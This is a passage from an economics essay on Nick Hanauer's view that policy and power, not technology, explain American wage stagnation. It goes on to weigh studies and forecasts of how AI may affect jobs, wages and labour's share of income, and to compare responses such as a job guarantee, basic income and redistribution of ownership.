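Overtime, which Hanauer emphasizes heavily, explains less than 1% of the gap. The minimum wage explains none of it, because its effects probably don't reach the middle of the pay scale. Yet the summary of Pitchfork Economics' *The Policy Choices That Suppressed American Wages* says the accounting puts a dollar figure on every trickle-down policy, and that policies designed to suppress wages largely caused the rise in inequality. The figures estimate effects and can't show what policymakers intended. The report is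 part of the institute's project on unequal bargaining power, which Hanauer's foundation helped fund, and Mishel and Bivens thank him for his assistance. As with the RAND study, readers can check the sources and assumptions.

### Unions, wage floors and employers

The estimate for unions has some of the best evidence behind it. Mishel and Bivens use a 2021 model by Nicole Fortin, Thomas Lemieux and Neil Lloyd to compare actual wages with what people would have earned if unions had not declined. The model includes workers outside unions, whose employers often used to follow union pay. By this estimate, the decline lowered median wages by 11.6% for men and 7.9% for all workers, and it accounts for a third of the growth in the gap between 90th-percentile and median wages.

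Technology may have helped weaken unions, but Mishel and Bivens cite research that attributes less than a fifth of the decline in private-sector collective bargaining to automation and globalization together, and most of the rest to employers' tactics and weak legal protection. If that is right, most of the effect of union decline on wages is independent of technology.

In the same model, the fall in the real minimum wage reduced pay at the 10th percentile by 16.7% between 1979 and 2017. Actual pay there fell by 2.1%, so low-wage workers would otherwise have had a substantial raise. This strongly supports Hanauer's view of the lowest-paid jobs, but it doesn't explain the stagnation of median pay.

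Economists measure employers' power to set wages by how many workers leave when pay falls. One study that Mishel and Bivens cite implies that a typical firm that cut pay by 10% would eventually lose only about 8.5% of its staff. In a perfectly competitive market, it would lose nearly everyone. Other studies find that employers hold wages 20–50% below what workers' output would justify. Two studies find that this power has grown since the late 1990s, but another finds no change between 2003 and 2012.

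Neither a constant level of employer power nor a constant rate of automation can explain a change in wages. Mishel and Bivens therefore argue that employers have always had power over wages, but that unions, minimum wages and low unemployment used to limit it. Acemoglu similarly argues that new tasks no longer offset automation as they once did.

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers similarly argued in 2020 that a loss of worker power explains both slow wage growth and the falling labor share. They documented a decline in the rents that workers receive but, as Acemoglu and Restrepo point out, did not examine automation's part in it. Rents would fall if employers broke the unions, but also if machines replaced union members.

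### Why the percentages cannot be added

The main estimates answer different questions:

| Estimate | What it tries to explain | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, automation | Growth in wage inequality between groups of workers, 1980–2016 | 52% |
| Mishel and Bivens, policy and business practices | Gap between productivity and median pay, 1979–2017 | 76% |
| Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd, decline of unions | Growth in the gap between high and median wages, 1979–2017 | 33% |

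Wage inequality between groups can grow while median pay keeps up with productivity, if the top groups gain and the bottom groups lose. This inequality can also stay the same while owners take a larger share from every group of workers. The 52% of the rise in between-group inequality attributed to automation therefore can't simply fill in the 24% of the gap between productivity and median pay that the policy account leaves unexplained.

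The percentages would not add up to 100 even if every study measured the same thing, because the causes interact. Suppose a machine takes over a union job that pays $30 an hour, and the worker's next job, without a union, pays $20. Without the machine, the worker would still earn $30, so automation explains the whole $10 loss. But if a union had secured $30 in the next job, there would also be no loss, so weak unions explain all of it too. Hanauer's remedy would work for this person unless the higher wage led the new employer to automate the job as well.

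## How the argument applies to AI

Hanauer expects artificial intelligence to disrupt many jobs, but he doesn't believe it will leave large numbers of people permanently without work. Some people building AI disagree. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, calls that forecast highly unlikely.

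Hanauer argued at Brookings in 2015 that there will be jobs for as long as people have problems, even if nobody can foresee which jobs. As an example, he said that the United States had about 50,000 yoga studios, by his count, and that government forecasters 40 years earlier would have predicted none. He also said that robots can't take everyone's jobs because they "do not eat." He reasoned that if machines flipped all the burgers and nobody earned a wage, nobody could buy the burgers.

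History supports the first argument. But a problem creates a job only if somebody will pay for a solution and a person can provide it more cheaply or better than a machine. Earlier machines could each do only a narrow range of tasks, so people had plenty of others to move to. Software that learns new tasks as quickly as they appear would leave people fewer.

### Who buys the burgers

The second argument fails for an individual company. Suppose a company can save $50 million a year in wages by replacing its staff, who spend 1% of those wages on its products. It would lose only $500,000 in sales, so it goes ahead. If every company does the same, they may all lose customers, but none can prevent that by keeping its own workers.

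Total spending might not collapse either, because the lost wages become profits or lower prices. Owners can spend their profits on luxuries or new machines. Dollars & Sense's *The Plutonomy—AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis* (2026) recalls a 2005 Citigroup memo that described the United States, Britain and Canada as economies powered by a wealthy minority. In a May webinar, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) attributed about half of American growth in 2025 to data-center construction and to spending by people whose shares had risen in the AI boom. Such an economy would sell fewer everyday goods and more computing equipment, but it could keep growing for some time while many people had little to spend.

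If owners saved the money instead, demand would fall and the government would have to make up the difference with lower interest rates or public spending. The argument about robots and demand is therefore a weak forecast, though it gives businesses a reason to support policies that keep their customers solvent. Hanauer told the Brookings audience that people choose their economic arrangements.

### Scarce skills and a McDonald's wage

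David Autor of MIT gave Hanauer a more hopeful account of AI in the conversation that Pitchfork Economics recorded in late 2024 and replayed in February 2026. He said the automation of routine work had pushed many people without degrees into food service, cleaning and security, where pay is low partly because most adults can do the work without special training. Autor thinks AI could reverse some of this by extending what people with moderate training can do. For example, a nurse could take on more of a patient's care, and someone with basic electrical skills could attempt a harder job, though a complete novice using the same tool might start a fire.

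Hanauer asked why these workers would share in the benefits. He said an administrative assistant with a computer can do perhaps ten times as much as one with a typewriter, yet earns less. Autor replied that pay depends largely on whether a skill remains scarce, and that truck drivers' wages have lagged their productivity partly because many people can drive trucks. Hanauer answered that power explains why some McDonald's workers make $20 an hour while others make $7.25 for the same job.

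This is a better comparison than his barista and auto worker, because the job and the brand are the same. It still exaggerates the difference in pay. California requires large fast-food chains to pay at least $20 an hour, while $7.25 is the federal minimum, and restaurants in states without a higher minimum often have to pay more than that to attract staff. Prices also differ from place to place. But a law that raises pay without changing the work is good evidence that scarcity alone doesn't determine wages.

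Autor largely agreed. He said occupations rank in a similar order by pay in almost every country, but the pay gaps between them vary enormously, and he accepted that those gaps reflect choices about power. Scarcity can explain why nurses earn more than burger cooks nearly everywhere, while unions and wage laws help determine how much more.

The AI tools Autor hopes for would let many more people do expert work, but they would also make that expertise less scarce. Autor acknowledged that doctors, lawyers and programmers might lose while their customers gained from lower prices. A nurse using such tools would gain only if her training and judgment stayed valuable and employers had to compete for them. Autor named competition, worker voice and labor standards among the conditions. He described his account as a possibility rather than a prediction, and Hanauer thought it possible but not probable.

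They also agreed that transitions can be terrible for the people who live through them. Autor said the country could manage a 20-year switch to self-driving trucks, because drivers would retire and fewer young people would join the trade. He said it would be a crisis if the switch happened all at once on New Year's Day.

### The pandemic comparison

Kathryn Edwards, the labor economist who co-wrote the RAND income study, thinks a good policy response could handle even sudden job losses from AI. On a 2026 episode of Pitchfork Economics, she said the American economy lost 22.5 million jobs in five weeks at the start of the pandemic. The government expanded unemployment support and sent cash to families, and the labor market recovered within three years. The estimates of AI job losses she had seen were lower, ranging from 5 million to 15 million.

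The pandemic showed that the government can replace lost income quickly and on a huge scale. It is weaker evidence that the government can help people find new work, because most of the jobs had only paused. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 23.1 million unemployed people in April 2020, and 18.1 million of them said their layoff was temporary. Restaurants needed cooks and waiters again when they reopened, but a translator whose clients have switched to software has no old job to return to.

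Autor's example of Pittsburgh is closer to what permanent replacement might look like. The city recovered from the loss of steel and coal, but the people who prosper there now work in education and health care and aren't the former steelworkers. He added that, as a share of GDP, the United States spends about a tenth as much as Denmark on retraining people and getting them back to work.

Edwards proposes different help for short-term and long-term unemployment. She wants a benefit lasting about six weeks that workers can claim without waiting for their former employer to respond, which can now take 21 days. People still out of work after nine months to a year would enter a separate program. It could pay for a move, help them start a business, or support them through accelerated training as teachers or nurses. She also wants better pay and conditions in the low-wage jobs that displaced workers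 might have to take.

### Shared security, basic income and guaranteed jobs

In *Shared Security, Shared Growth* (2015), Hanauer and Rolf proposed a remedy for insecure work in general. Every worker would have a benefits account that follows them from job to job, and each employer or gig platform would contribute in proportion to the work done. To fund 20 paid days off in a 260-day working year, a company that paid a driver $100 would add $7.70. The plan also included unemployment insurance, a $15 federal minimum wage and a much higher overtime threshold. It would help someone whose office job was replaced by a string of contracts, but it would do less for someone who found no paid work, because contributions stop when wages stop.

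Hanauer has changed his mind about universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement. At Brookings he was "incredibly intrigued" by it, but in the episode with Edwards he called it "dumb" and endorsed a federal job guarantee. He argued that UBI solves a problem that need not exist, because requiring large companies to pay workers enough to live without food stamps would remove 90% of the challenge. That reasoning assumes people have employers, so it doesn't address what happens if AI leaves millions without jobs.

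It is also hard to reconcile with his theory of wages. Scott Santens, a basic-income advocate on the Brookings panel, argued that a guaranteed income would give workers the power to refuse bad jobs. Hanauer agreed at the time that it could constructively shift power from owners to workers. Edwards sees some merit in this version of UBI, but objects that $20,000 a year wouldn't buy both health insurance and child care. She would offer the long-term unemployed the option of a public job, but avoids calling this a guarantee.

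A job guarantee could raise workers' bargaining power too, since private employers would have to match the public wage to keep their staff. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, has proposed something similar. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He puts full employment ahead of cash payments because workers with several job offers can demand better pay.

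### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

There is no sign yet of mass unemployment from AI, but there are signs of trouble for young people entering certain occupations. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

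From the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Companies mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by 6%.

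Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim to have shown that AI caused this gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of it predates ChatGPT. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, so AI is a plausible cause of at least part of it.

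Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a government household survey covering June to August 2026. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and found no significant rise in recent graduates' relative unemployment. The result held when they included people who want a job but don't count as unemployed. Both studies may be right, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a café instead is missing from the exposed occupations in the first study but isn't counted as unemployed in the second. The harm would then depend on how much worse the café job is, and Hanauer's wage policies address that part of the problem.

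White-collar hiring as a whole also appears slow. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research groups, estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its 2005–2019 path. According to Irwin and Brown, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that high interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic could explain some of the shortfall.

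The evidence on wages is less consistent. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Edlich and Slok estimate that real wage growth since 2023 has been 6.7% lower in the occupations that use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. They put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The bottom quarter of earners lost 10.7%, while top earners showed no significant effect. They conclude that companies are keeping the productivity gains by holding down pay, as Hanauer would expect.

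Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found the reverse, with employment adjusting and base pay barely changing. The Apollo method removes fixed differences between occupations but not differences in their earlier wage trends. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) found that wages in AI-exposed occupations were already growing more slowly from 2015 to 2019, before generative AI existed. The Apollo estimate may therefore include a slowdown that began for other reasons.

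Economy-wide studies mostly find that AI has had little effect on employment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear relationship between AI and total employment. It also cites a study of one freelance platform, where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Similarly, Hanauer's co-host Paul Constant said in the Edwards episode that at least a dozen people he knew had lost work to AI, starting with freelance writers. Hanauer couldn't think of anyone he knew who had.

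Better data would help. Beech (2026) notes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that federal surveys often record only whether a company uses AI and don't connect the answer to its workers' jobs. But even from perfect data on today's employment, researchers could infer little about what happens when companies adopt much more capable systems.

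### Two views of the same inequality

The Economic Policy Institute takes nearly the same position as Hanauer. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that growth elsewhere can more than make up for jobs lost to technology if total demand stays high. Their best example is again the late 1990s, when low unemployment brought healthy raises even as the internet spread. They want stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment, and they see little use for labor policies aimed specifically at AI. In the 2026 webinar, the institute's economists still described their level of alarm as low.

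The economist Paul Krugman also doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment, but he expects it to hurt pay. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he argues that AI investment is crowding out housing and manufacturing. Data centers absorb enormous amounts of capital and employ very few people, so moving money into them reduces demand for labor. He expects slower wage growth, perhaps even falling real wages, and a faster decline in labor's share of income, which was already shrinking.

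The institute's economists and Krugman disagree about where the pressure on wages comes from. The economists think technology mainly determines how fast the economy grows, while policy and institutions determine who benefits. Krugman thinks the investment boom itself weakens workers' position, even if employers' legal powers stay the same. His argument depends on the economy being close to capacity, so that building a data center takes workers and capital away from houses and factories. If those resources were idle, the data center would add to demand instead. Krugman is close to Hanauer on the importance of existing inequality, which Krugman expects to magnify AI's harms.

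### If employers no longer need workers

Both views assume that employers will keep needing large numbers of people, and workers' bargaining power depends on that need. A strike hurts an employer because the work stops, and a worker can turn down a poor offer because another company wants to hire. If AI could do a $30-an-hour job for $5 an hour, a union that demanded $30 would have little leverage. Technology would then have caused the loss of power that Hanauer treats as the alternative to a technological explanation.

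In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author, considers an extreme case in which computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. As that power grows, the economy automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth, although people may keep some less essential work. A person's wage then settles at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If that is $15 an hour for an accountant's work, the accountant earns about $15 an hour however rich the economy becomes. Workers whose skills take a lot of computing power to reproduce could still earn good wages, but labor's share of income approaches zero because output keeps growing with computing power.

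In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model what happens to wages as machines master increasingly complex tasks. AGI here means AI that can do every task a person can. If there is always a large enough supply of harder tasks for people, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall sooner if automation outpaces investment and leaves too many workers competing for the remaining tasks. Hanauer's belief that human problems never run out resembles the first scenario, but that scenario also requires people to stay better than machines at solving enough of them. Customers might also prefer a human for some work, so jobs such as teaching yoga could be among the last to be automated.

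Neither model shows that AI will reach this point, and a government could still divide the gains in both. Suppose output per person doubles from $100 to $200 while the labor share falls from 60% to 10%. Wages fall from $60 to $20. A new 25% tax on the other $180 would raise $45, enough to bring the average worker's income to $65 if the tax didn't reduce output. Public ownership of part of the AI industry could do the same through dividends. The Economic Policy Institute similarly concluded in its webinar that if AI does devalue labor, "ownership has to be redistributed."

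Hanauer could accept this and still say that power determines who gains. But the power would have to come from votes and property rights, because higher labor standards don't help people no company wants to employ. Even his job guarantee would depend on taxpayers rather than the market value of the work. Autor warned him that a society where most people are wards of the state is politically unstable, since those who see themselves as producing the income will ask why they should support everyone else. That is a reason to settle taxes and ownership early, while strikes can still cost employers money.
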